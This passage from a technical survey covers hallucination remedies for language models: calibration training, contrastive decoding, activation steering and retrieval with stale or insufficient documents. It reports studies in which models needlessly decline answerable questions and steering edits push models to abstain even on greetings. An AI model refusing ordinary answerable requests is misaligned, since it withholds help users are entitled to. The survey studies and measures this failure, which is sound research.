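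Damani and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, often with some or all of the relevant paragraphs removed, and another on mathematics. They tested the HotpotQA model on six unfamiliar question sets and the mathematics model on five. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence. The classifier in the table is a separate language model trained to judge the answers.

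| Training | Calibration error, familiar | Calibration error, unfamiliar | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, correctness plus classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, with Brier score | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, correctness plus classifier | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
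| Mathematics, with Brier score | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Training with the Brier score lowered accuracy only slightly. On HotpotQA, the model got 62.1% of answers right, compared with 63.0% when it was rewarded only for correctness. The training also made the model less brittle by one measure, because its stated confidence on unfamiliar questions was more reliable than the untrained model's, which had a calibration error of 0.40.

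But calibration was still much worse on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. For the HotpotQA model, calibration error rose from 3 points to 21, while AUROC barely moved. The model could still rank its answers about as well as before, but its confidence percentages were no longer accurate. If the shop showed only answers with at least 80% confidence, it would still tend to withhold the weaker ones, but far fewer than 80% of the answers it showed might be right. The mathematics classifier did worse, as its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.55, and it could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

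Che and colleagues recommend the same kind of reward to fix the collapse. Because the model must always report its confidence, it can't cut off the training signal by abstaining. They also advise giving correctness more weight than the Brier score. With equal weights, as in Damani and colleagues' reward, the incentive to improve vanishes as the chance of being right approaches zero.

In their test, coverage on the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 47% to about 80% on the kind of question mix that had made the abstaining version stop answering. Accuracy and the Brier score also improved. But they used a small classifier to read confidence from the model's internal activity, so the result doesn't show that confidence stated in words would work as well.

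*RL-ARC* (2026), an October follow-up, keeps the combination of correctness and Brier score but also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. This could help if the reasoning contains doubts that aren't reflected in the final confidence figure. A developer would still need graded answers from a new domain to find out how often answers given with 80% confidence are correct there.

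## Changing how the model decodes or represents an answer

A developer can also reduce hallucination without retraining the model. Contrastive decoding changes how the system picks each word, and activation steering changes the model's internal states while it writes. Both are meant to bring out facts the model has learned but fails to state. In tests on open models, these methods often worked, but they also changed how much the models said, whether the models accepted the contents of a document in the prompt, and how reliably they declined harmful requests. A test with only factual questions would miss most of these effects.

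Both methods leave the model's weights unchanged, but, as Huang explains, contrastive decoding needs the probabilities of possible next words, and steering needs the model's internal states. A company that uses a commercial model through a text interface usually can't get either.

### Contrasting two predictions

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Contrastive decoding compares two such predictions and favours tokens that do better in one than in the other. Huang gives a general formula that covers many versions:

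score(w) = a log p₊(w) − b log p₋(w)

Here p₊ is the prediction the developer prefers, p₋ is a reference prediction, and a and b are weights. If b is zero, the score ranks tokens as ordinary decoding does. If a and b are both 1, the score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, took both predictions from the same model. A model passes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one makes a prediction. DoLa also reads a prediction from an earlier layer and uses it as the reference. The idea is that early layers settle what kind of word would fit, while later layers add more of the facts. Their example is the capital of Washington State. Seattle looks plausible at every layer, but Olympia, the right answer, gains probability in the later ones. With invented figures, the calculation looks like this:

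| Token | Final layer | Earlier layer | Ratio | Probability after contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 11% |
| Olympia | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 89% |
| banana | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | excluded |

Ordinary decoding would pick Seattle. The contrast gives Seattle a score of log 1 = 0 and Olympia a score of log 8 ≈ 2.1, so it ranks Olympia above Seattle. But "banana" would beat both with 4.6, because dividing one tiny probability by another can give a large ratio. DoLa therefore considers only tokens whose final-layer probability is at least a tenth of the top token's, a cutoff of 0.05 here.

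The choice of reference determines which tokens the contrast favours. In context-aware decoding, the reference is the same model without the supplied passage, so the contrast favours tokens that the passage made more likely. Other versions use a smaller model as the reference, or one deliberately made to hallucinate. None of these differences directly measures truth. Huang points out that a token can gain probability from layer to layer because the model is becoming more confident in a mistake. If a passage contains a wrong date, context-aware decoding may promote that date.

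DoLa's settings also depend somewhat on the questions used to tune it. At each token, DoLa picks the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's, but only from a group of layers that the developer chose using validation questions. Chuang and colleagues warn that a simpler version with one fixed layer is sensitive to the kind of data, and they designed the token-by-token choice partly to reduce this sensitivity.

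### What DoLa changed besides truthfulness

The original tests used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A grading model labels each answer as true or false and as informative or uninformative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. The table shows results as percentages of questions for two sizes of LLaMA, a family of open models from 2023.

| Model and decoding | True | Informative | Both | Declined |
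|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33B, ordinary | 62.5 | 69.0 | 31.7 | 38.1 |
| 33B, contrast with a smaller model | 81.5 | 45.0 | 36.7 | 62.7 |
| 33B, DoLa | 56.4 | 92.4 | 49.1 | 8.2 |
| 65B, ordinary | 50.2 | 84.5 | 34.8 | 19.1 |
| 65B, contrast with a smaller model | 75.0 | 57.9 | 43.4 | 44.6 |
| 65B, DoLa | 54.3 | 94.7 | 49.2 | 4.8 |

Two versions of the same formula had opposite effects on LLaMA 33B. Contrasting it with a smaller model made it much more truthful, largely because it declined nearly two-thirds of the questions. With DoLa, the model declined far less often and its truth score fell by about six points, but it gave many more answers that were both true and informative. Counting only false answers would favor the smaller-model contrast, at 18.5% against DoLa's 43.6%, even though that method made the model decline most questions.

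Contrasting with a smaller model also lowered LLaMA 33B's accuracy on the GSM8K arithmetic problems from 33.8% to 28.4%, while DoLa raised it slightly, to 35.5%.

### Adding a direction to the internal states

A model's internal state at each token is a long list of numbers. To steer the model, a developer can collect its states for true answers and for false ones, average each group, and subtract the false average from the true one. This gives a direction from false towards true. Adding a multiple of that direction to the model's states as it generates text should make true answers more likely.

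Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, applied this to attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They trained a probe on each head of LLaMA 7B to tell true TruthfulQA answers from false ones, and the best probe was right 83.3% of the time. They then edited only the heads with the most accurate probes:

new output = old output + α × σ × direction

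In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along the direction, and α is the strength of the edit. With α = 2, each chosen head's output moves by two standard deviations. This shift is the same at every token and for every question, whether or not the model was about to make a mistake.

Huang reports that the edit raised LLaMA 7B's combined score for truth and informativeness from 30.5 to 42.3. But it also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary web text unrelated to the test. The model's loss on that text, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 2.16 to 2.41. This means the typical probability it gave to the token that actually came next fell from about 11.5% to 9.0%.

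Li, Patel and colleagues found that stronger edits made the model's answers more truthful but less helpful. They had no theory for choosing the best strength and suggested finding it by trial and error. Their edit also improved results on three other question sets, but by less than on TruthfulQA, which they had used to find the direction of the edit.

### Trusting memory over a supplied document

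An edit that helps a model state what it remembers can cause errors when the prompt contains newer information. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* by putting altered facts in prompts to the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat and asking questions that required combining several facts.

One question asks for the official language of a country, which the model must identify by working out who created the television show WWE Velocity, who that person's spouse is, and where the spouse is a citizen. The prompt states that Stan Lee created the show and that the official language of the United States is German. Stan Lee's wife was an American citizen, so a model answers "German" if it follows the prompt and "English" if it relies on memory.

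The team compared the unmodified models with five factuality methods. Three were contrastive: DoLa, contrast with a smaller model, and contrast with a version made to hallucinate. The other two were inference-time intervention and TruthX, which edits more of the model's internal states. Each cell below gives the 7B result, then the 13B result, in percent. The TruthfulQA column shows a multiple-choice score for how much probability the model gives to true answers, and the other columns show accuracy on altered facts.

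| Method | TruthfulQA | Ten worked examples in the prompt | Ten examples with written reasoning | Split into sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 / 55.6 | 81.3 / 86.1 | 82.5 / 86.3 | 54.5 / 63.8 |
| DoLa | 60.8 / 61.8 | 66.5 / 70.2 | 62.5 / 70.3 | 39.4 / 35.6 |
| Contrast with a smaller model | – / 54.9 | – / 67.1 | – / 64.9 | – / 38.6 |
| Contrast with a hallucinating version | 69.1 / 67.5 | 64.9 / 72.4 | 60.5 / 67.6 | 29.8 / 39.5 |
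| Inference-time intervention | 54.7 / 53.4 | 67.5 / 74.2 | 65.7 / 65.7 | 31.5 / 34.5 |
| TruthX | 73.9 / – | 32.7 / – | 26.5 / – | 22.6 / – |

Every method lowered accuracy on altered facts in every setting. TruthX had the largest gain on TruthfulQA and the largest loss on altered facts. Inference-time intervention and the smaller-model contrast did not meaningfully improve TruthfulQA results in these tests, yet they lowered accuracy on altered facts by at least 11 points.

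Adding worked examples to the prompt helped all the models, but the edited models still scored lower than the unmodified ones. With only three examples, the 7B model scored 68.5% unmodified, about 50% to 52% with DoLa, inference-time intervention or the hallucinating contrast, and 26.7% with TruthX. Written reasoning helped the unmodified models slightly but hurt nearly all the edited ones. Bi and colleagues suggest that the extra steps gave the edited models more chances to recall old facts.

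Every method also made tokens for the new fact less likely and tokens for the remembered fact more likely. With TruthX, the remembered fact was on average more likely than the new one. With the two steering methods, adding the altered facts to the prompt also changed the model's internal states less than it did in the unmodified model.

Not every loss shows reliance on memory, because a few wrong answers came from models that failed to follow the required format. The difficulty of combining several facts could also explain some losses, but the losses were mostly larger when the team split each question into single steps. Because the altered facts were false, a model that rejected them was sometimes right about the world. Whether rejecting them is a fault depends on the product. A general assistant probably should question a claim that German is the official language of the United States,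 but a shop's support assistant should treat the shop's documents as the authority.

For the shop, this form of brittleness appears only when a fact changes. Suppose the assistant has learned that the returns period is 30 days, and its prompt includes the shop's current policy. While the policy is still 30 days, tests can't reveal the harm in an edit that makes the assistant rely more on memory. If the shop then cuts the period to 14 days and updates the prompt, only one number in the input changes, but the edited assistant is more likely than the unedited one to give customers the wrong deadline.

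On FActScore, which checks the individual claims in longer answers, DoLa raised the 13B model's score from 52.5% to 59.8%, but the share of prompts it responded to fell from 77.0% to 55.8%. Some of the gain may have come from answering fewer prompts. Testing this would require comparing scores at the same response rate.

### Models that correct their sources

Models sometimes override a document even when the model hasn't been edited. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, changed names and other details in 1,000 Wikipedia texts and asked models to summarise, rephrase or answer questions about them. If a text called Confucius an American philosopher and the summary called him Chinese, they counted the summary as unfaithful. The correction is true, but it would mislead a teacher who used the summary to find out what a student had written.

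In summaries, GPT-4o restored the original fact in just over 5% of cases, roughly twice as often as the smaller GPT-4o mini. Llama 3.1 8B also did this about twice as often as Llama 3.2 1B. This fits the idea that models with more knowledge are more likely to correct a text. All these models are old, so current rates may be quite different.

The position of the altered detail mattered more than the model's size. GPT-4o corrected 11.8% of altered details in the first quarter of a text, 2.4% in the middle half and 1.0% in the last quarter. This may be partly because summaries mention more of the details that come early.

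Instructing GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to use only the supplied text cut the rate roughly in half. The shop should therefore try such an instruction before it changes the decoding, and it should require any edit that strengthens memory to pass the same test.

### Fewer mistakes or less detail

Models that describe images have a similar problem, because a model that mentions fewer objects has fewer chances to invent one. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (September 2026) looked for this effect by testing six methods on three models and three benchmarks, for a total of 54 configurations. Two methods used contrastive decoding, two adjusted the model's attention and two edited its internal states.

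Two of the benchmarks measure both hallucination and informativeness. CHAIR counts the invented and real objects mentioned in captions, and AMBER does much the same for longer descriptions. Hallucinations and real objects mostly rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.73 on CHAIR and 0.70 on AMBER. Each correlation is based on few data points, so the exact values don't mean much, but the pattern was similar on both benchmarks. If a method improved the model's grasp of the image, hallucinations would fall while the number of real objects held steady or rose.

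Only some of the methods made the models more cautious. The two contrastive methods made descriptions longer and richer, so they mentioned more real objects and more invented ones. A method called AFTER had the lowest hallucination rate on AMBER but left out more of what was in the image. On CHAIR, CAAC and CEI reduced hallucination without losing real objects. This shows that the trade-off isn't inevitable, although members of the same team had developed both methods. No method both reduced hallucination and increased informativeness.

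The third benchmark, MMStar, tests broader skills with questions that a model can't answer without looking at the image. Results there were mixed:

- On fine-grained perception, only two of 18 combinations gained more than one percentage point, and most lost accuracy.
- AFTER improved one model's coarse perception by 7.2 points but lowered its mathematics score by 4.4.
- AGLA, which adjusts attention, raised another model's mathematics score by 6.4 points and lowered its science and technology score by 10.4.
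- No method raised the average score on more than one of the three models.

The last result suggests that a developer can't assume an edit that worked on an old model will work on a new one. But all three models have about 7 billion parameters and date from 2023 or early 2024, so larger and newer models may respond differently. Fazli and colleagues also used each method's default settings, and tuning those settings for each model might have improved the results.

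### When an edit spreads to other behaviour

An edit can work on the developer's test and still fail when the inputs change. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) tested steering methods that reduce over-refusal and methods that reduce statements unsupported by a supplied text. It checked for damage to fluency and unrelated abilities, to closely related behaviour, and to that related behaviour after a distribution shift. The methods had their intended effects and mostly passed the first two checks, but they consistently failed the third. Of the evidence on steering, this bears most directly on brittleness, because a developer who ran only the usual checks would have judged the edits safe.

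In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a direction from three kinds of unanswerable question: those with missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics problems and questions with false premises. Adding this direction made three models abstain on 88% to 93% of ordinary trivia questions that they would otherwise have answered. It therefore made the models withhold answers in general rather than helping them notice which questions they couldn't answer.

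The edit made the models abstain even in small talk. On 50 conversational openers, their abstention rates rose from 8–14% to 64–90%. Before the edit, one model answered "Hey man, what's up?" with a friendly remark, but afterward it replied that there was no previous conversation or context. An edit of the same size in a random direction had almost no effect, so the cause wasn't just general disruption. But Lim and colleagues had chosen a strength that gave close to the maximum effect on their question sets, and a weaker edit might not affect small talk.

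One possible remedy is to vary the edit with the input. *Dr. No* (2026), a steering method for models that handle images, includes a version that measures how active the model's abstention-related features are. It steers strongly when they are active and weakly or not at all otherwise. This should prevent needless abstention on answerable questions, but only if those features still respond correctly to unfamiliar inputs. For the shop's air conditioners, the activity measurement would need testing as much as the edit.

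Edits for truthfulness can also weaken safety refusals. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2026) found in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* that increasing factual accuracy often made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. They traced this to components that carry information about both hallucination and refusal, so a change aimed at one also affects the other. Lim and colleagues found a related effect when they suppressed abstention, even though they derived the direction for doing so only from harmless questions. A developer who tries to reduce over-abstention this way could weaken the model's safeguards without using any harmful material.

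Researchers disagree about how much knowledge-based and safety-based refusals overlap inside a model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compared closely matched prompts and found a large shared direction, along with smaller parts specific to each kind. Lim and colleagues used more varied question sets and found only partial alignment, which didn't fully explain the effect on safety. A developer therefore can't rule out harm by checking that the two directions look different, and has to run safety tests on the edited model.

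Mahmoud and colleagues propose protecting refusals during fine-tuning by using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks internal states into simpler features, to distinguish features linked to refusal from those linked to hallucination. Training then avoids changing the refusal features. After fine-tuning on harmless commonsense questions with this method, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe responses to 0.6% of one set of harmful requests, compared with 2.9% after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning and 0.8% before fine-tuning. The protection lowered average accuracy on seven tasks only slightly, from 76.4% to 75.1%.

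However, this remedy applies to fine-tuning and doesn't repair edits made while the model is answering. It also needs a trained sparse autoencoder, which Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge may make it impractical at scale.

### Testing an edit before release

Huang defines the repair rate as the share of originally wrong answers that the edit makes right, and the harm rate as the share of originally right answers that it makes wrong. A developer should measure both by running the original and edited models on the same questions, because the same net gain can come from very different combinations of the two.

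Suppose the shop's untuned assistant gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. One edit corrects 60 of the 200 wrong answers, a repair rate of 30%, and breaks 20 of the 800 right ones, a harm rate of 2.5%. Another corrects 140 (70%) and breaks 100 (12.5%). Both edits raise the total to 840.

Suppose customers then start asking easier questions, and the original model would get 950 in 1,000 right. There would be fewer errors to correct and more right answers to break. At the same rates, the first edit would correct 15 answers and break about 24, a net loss of 9. The second would correct 35 and break about 119, a net loss of 84, even though both edits looked equally good on the old questions.

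The other checks look for the side effects described above:

| What to test | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Coverage, and correct details per answer | Errors fall because the model says less |
| The same question with a correct document, a misleading one and one that omits the answer | The model ignores updates, or repeats whatever it reads |
| A document with a fact that has recently changed | The model gives the old fact |
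| Greetings, writing tasks and arithmetic | The model abstains or gets worse where hallucination wasn't the problem |
| Standard safety tests, including reworded requests | The model declines fewer harmful requests |
| A random direction of the same size, for steering | It has a similar effect, so the chosen direction isn't responsible |

The developer should run these checks at several strengths, since a weaker edit may keep most of the benefit with fewer side effects. As with tuning, the developer should keep at least one product type out of the data used to find the direction or choose the layers. The developer should also compare the edit with a plain instruction in the prompt, which is easier to inspect and remove.

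A steering direction is specific to one model's internal states. If the shop replaces that model or fine-tunes it further, it has to find the direction again and repeat every test.

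## Adding retrieved evidence

Retrieval reduces hallucination by giving the model a document to answer from, so it relies less on memory. The system, often called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), searches a collection for passages related to the question and puts them in the prompt. The answer will be right only if the search finds the right passage, the model uses it, and the passage is current. A common check is whether the answer matches the passage, but this can't detect an out-of-date passage.

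Retrieval can greatly improve accuracy. Huang reports an early result for GPT-4 on FreshQA, a 2023 question set that includes many facts that change over time. Adding search results to the prompt raised accuracy by 47.0 points when every claim in the response had to be right, and by 31.4 points when mainly the central answer counted. Using five search results instead of one raised accuracy by 9.2 points, but going from ten to fifteen added only 2.0. But retrieval doesn't eliminate hallucination. *SoK* (2026), a review of retrieval systems, cites legal research tools that had hallucination rates of up to 33% even though they searched for evidence.

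Retrieval can also make a system less brittle. When the shop starts selling air conditioners, it can add their manuals to the collection without retraining anything. But if the shop forgets to add them, the search will still return a page, perhaps one about cleaning a kettle's filter, and the model has to detect that it doesn't answer the question.

### Related passages that don't contain the answer

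*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied what models do with such passages. It calls the context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. In an example from *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), the question is which laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error is named after. A passage saying that the room was at CERN is sufficient, but a closely related one explaining what a 404 error means is not. The answer in a sufficient passage doesn't have to be true, so a system can check sufficiency before anyone knows the right answer, but an outdated passage can pass the check.

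The team hand-labelled 115 deliberately difficult question-passage pairs. The table shows the percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

| Model | Sufficient context | Insufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

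All four models abstained at least half the time when the context was insufficient. But when Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude answered anyway, about four in five of their answers were wrong. Each column covers only 50 to 65 questions, so small differences between models mean little.

Larger tests on standard question sets compared models with and without retrieved passages. Adding retrieval reduced Claude's abstention rate from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Many of the new answers were right, so a fall in abstention isn't bad in itself. However, Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The second figure covers only questions for which the search had failed, and these may be harder, so the passages may not have caused the whole increase.

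Withholding an answer whenever the context is insufficient would lose many right answers, because the leading models got 35% to 62% of such questions right on the standard sets. They could answer some of these without the passage, and for others the passage supplied one missing fact or cleared up an ambiguity. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence to decide which answers to withhold. At about 70% coverage, this raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on HotpotQA by more than 5 points over using confidence alone, but it made no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue.

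Fine-tuning worked less well. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with retrieval originally abstained on 11.8% of MuSiQue questions and got 59.4% wrong. The team then trained it on 2,000 examples, a fifth of which had insufficient context and "I don't know" as the answer. After training, it abstained on only 2.2% and got 74.8% wrong. When trained without any "I don't know" examples, the model never abstained, so including them increased abstention only slightly.

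### Declining when the answer is there

Nobody seems to have repeated this study on newer models. The nearest equivalent is *LIT-RAGBench*, for which Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) wrote 54 questions about invented companies and products, so that models couldn't answer from memory. They asked each question once with the necessary evidence and once with only related but unhelpful passages, and told the models to say so if they couldn't answer. Six more questions had contradictory or incomplete evidence. Each cell gives the Japanese result, then the English one.

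| Model | Handled missing or faulty evidence correctly | Abstained although the answer was there |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% / 96.7% | 14.8% / 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 90.0% / 93.3% | 3.7% / 9.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 88.3% | 0% / 9.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% / 83.3% | 20.4% / 22.2% |

The commercial models detected missing evidence much more often than the 2024 models had, though they were given different questions and an explicit instruction to decline. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at declining when it should, but it declined the most questions it should have answered. It was also brittle, needlessly declining 20 of the 54 questions in English translation but only 8 in the original Japanese. Models often abstained when a long table had been split into pieces and shuffled, even though the prompt contained every piece.

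*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found an even larger effect. The researchers took 100 questions that all the leading models in the study had answered correctly from a single passage, then altered the question or passage. The mildest changes introduced a slight uncertainty that a competent reader could resolve, while the stronger ones made the question unanswerable. GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the unanswerable questions, but it refused more than 60% of those that were still answerable. The prompt offered a set of refusal codes, which may have encouraged it to refuse. With several documents per question, even the best model refused when it should have, and gave the right reason, only 47.4% of the time.

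A strict instruction can stop a model from using what it knows. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, told a small Llama model to answer only from the supplied passages, then supplied three true but off-topic ones. The model abstained in all 147 runs. With no passages and permission to use its own knowledge, it answered 83.7% correctly. The test used only 37 different questions, mostly about famous subjects. Gemma had answered too readily, and the strict instruction probably explains much of the difference between the two models. Plainly irrelevant passages are also easier to reject than related ones.

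There is less evidence on the newest models. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra by removing the right answer from a list of options, not from a retrieved passage. Their abstention rates rose by only about 11 points, the largest rise among eight models.

### When sources disagree

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds of conflict: a passage can contradict the model's memory, passages can contradict each other, and the model's memory can contradict itself.

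Studies of the first kind seem to disagree about whether models follow their memory or the retrieved passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares an early experiment in which models answered from memory 47% of the time with a later one in which they followed the passage 96% of the time. The early experiment only swapped one name for another, whereas the later one used fluent passages written to support the false answer. How often a model follows a document therefore depends partly on how convincing the document is. The paper also cites a test in which plausible conflicting text reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7% on tasks that required its own knowledge.

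Small models are especially easy to mislead. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models gave 2,350 answers after reading a misleading passage. They repeated the planted error in 59.6% of these answers and gave the right answer from memory in 4.3%. The rest were wrong in other ways.

Labels that show where each account came from might help a model choose between conflicting accounts. Astute RAG, a method that Huang describes, compares retrieved passages with accounts that the model writes from memory. Keeping the source labels raised accuracy by 0.6 points overall, with a gain of 2.1 on Natural Questions and a loss of 0.7 on TriviaQA. The labels show whether an account was retrieved, but not whether it is reliable. Counting how many passages agree doesn't establish reliability either, because several may be copies of one article.

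An agent, a model that takes actions with software tools, may discover a conflict halfway through a task. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on pairs of tasks, one that the agent should complete and one that it should stop. In one task, a file was labeled as the 2024 version of a policy, while the official registry listed the 2025 version. Across eight kinds of problem, the best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

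Conflicts within a model's memory often involve facts that have changed. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found that models sometimes gave an outdated fact even though they had learned the newer one. Adding a date to the prompt recovered the newer fact in 61% to 81% of these cases. Dates help much less when the outdated fact is in a document.

### Documents that have gone out of date

Search engines for these systems usually rank passages by their similarity to the question. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when a policy changes from 30 days to 60, the old and new versions are almost equally similar to any question about it. It cites VersionRAG, which tracks document versions and answered 90% of a set of such questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

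Suppose the shop's assistant gets 1,000 questions about prices and answers 900. In 882 of those answers, the price matches the retrieved price list, so the assistant's groundedness, the share of its answers that the retrieved text supports, is 98%. The list is correct, so the other 18 answers are wrong. The shop then changes its prices, but nobody replaces the list in the search collection. The changes affect a third of the questions, including a third of the 882 that the assistant answered correctly.

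| Measure | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Groundedness | 98% | 98% |
| Wrong answers | 18 | 312 |
| Selective risk | 2% | 34.7% |

The assistant receives the same questions and passages as before, so it gives the same answers. A sufficiency check still passes, and the assistant's confidence should not change. A monitor that examines only the question, the passage and the answer therefore can't catch this failure. To detect it, the shop has to compare a sample of answers with an outside record, such as the prices at the till.

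An outdated document often leads a model to give a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly without help. For *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed, such as advice on beta-blockers after certain heart attacks. They took the questions a model answered correctly without help and added one document giving the old guidance. GPT-5.5 then got 74 of 83 medical questions wrong. It got a smaller share wrong in other areas, 12 of 46 legal questions and 4 of 33 on software and platform policies, though these samples are small.

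Telling a model to trust its documents makes it more likely to give up a right answer when a document is outdated. Without that instruction, the outdated document overturned 37% of right answers from a small Qwen model and 30% from a small Llama model. When the prompt told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 75% and 66%. Decoding that favours memory would also cause problems for the shop, because it tends to ignore genuine updates. The better remedy is to keep old documents out of the prompt or clearly mark them as old.

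A publication date alone often doesn't stop a model from using an outdated document. In 50 cases, Ahmed and colleagues changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. Two models with 70 billion or more parameters switched from the old answer to the new one in only 6 and 7 cases. When the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying, each switched in at least 47. Smaller models improved much less. The shop should therefore store an end date with each price list and include it in the prompt.

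Ranking newer documents higher also helped somewhat when the dates were accurate. The share of right answers that were overturned fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The ranking made little difference when dates were missing, and when dates were wrong, the search never selected the current document.

### Tests with altered passages

To find out which part of the system is failing, a developer can first give the model a verified passage directly. If this corrects 60 of the shop assistant's 100 known errors, the search probably caused those 60, and something else caused the other 40. The developer can then take the questions that the model answers correctly from the verified passage and change one thing at a time.

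| Change | What it isolates | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the passage but keep the related ones | Whether the model notices missing evidence | It abstains, or gives a right answer from memory if the product allows that |
| Replace it with an outdated version | Whether the model checks that the evidence still applies | It abstains or warns that the passage is out of date |
| Move it to the start, middle or end | Whether the model depends on position | The answer stays the same |
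| Add irrelevant passages | Whether extra text distracts the model | The answer stays the same |

Measuring the effect of retrieved passages alone requires keeping the instruction the same in every test. Fasolino's comparison of answers with and without passages also changed the instruction, so it can't show exactly how much the passages and the instruction each contributed.

The outdated passage should look like a real one. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes how to write passages whose date is the only sign of age, avoiding words like "previously". The developer should run the test with the question dated before the passage expired and again with it dated after, because a model that rejects every old document would pass only when the question is dated after expiry.

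For the last test, the developer should try several amounts of extra text, up to the most the system could retrieve. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), as the supplied text grew longer, most models invented more answers about things that didn't exist. GLM-4.6's rate rose from 10.2% to 78.6%, but Qwen3-Next-80B's fell from 40.9% with the shortest text to 15.2% with the longest.

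## Testing confidence and abstention on unfamiliar inputs

A confidence threshold that works on familiar questions may let through too many wrong answers or withhold too many correct ones when the questions are new. Experiments show both failures. They also show that confidence scores often get worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones when the inputs change. It is less clear how much hallucination fixes add to the problem. Some kinds of training do damage this ranking, but the clearest example comes from image classifiers.

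### The same threshold on new questions

Suppose the shop's assistant shows an answer only if its confidence is at least 0.8. The developers chose that threshold using 1,000 questions about kettles and toasters. They then test the same threshold on two new sets of 1,000 questions each, called shift A and shift B.

| Test | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning questions | 700 | 70 | 70% | 10% |
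| Shift A | 700 | 175 | 70% | 25% |
| Shift B | 200 | 20 | 20% | 10% |

Under shift A, the assistant abstains as often as before, so counting its "I don't know" replies would not reveal any change. Under shift B, its error rate looks fine, but 560 of the 800 answers it withholds would have been right, so it gives 180 right answers instead of 740. Losing 560 right answers to avoid 240 wrong ones makes sense only if a wrong answer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

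How much moving the threshold helps depends on how well the scores still rank right answers above wrong ones. Under shift A, the developers would raise the threshold. If the scores ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the assistant could give 583 answers with 58 wrong, which would bring risk back to 10%. If the scores ranked answers no better than chance, risk would stay near 25% at any threshold. Under shift B, the developers would lower the threshold until the assistant answered 700 questions again. Risk would then be about 3% if the scores ranked the withheld answers perfectly and about 24% if they ranked them no better than chance.

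A developer needs to know whether unfamiliar inputs changed the order of the model's confidence scores or only shifted them up or down. A new abstention threshold can correct a shift but not a change in order.

### When familiar and unfamiliar questions arrive together

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied a system that receives both familiar and unfamiliar questions. They trained BERT, a small early language model, on SQuAD, where the answer to each question is a phrase in a Wikipedia passage. They tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other sets, such as one based on news articles or web snippets. The model got 81% of the SQuAD questions right, 40% to 48% on four of the other sets, and 18% on the fifth.

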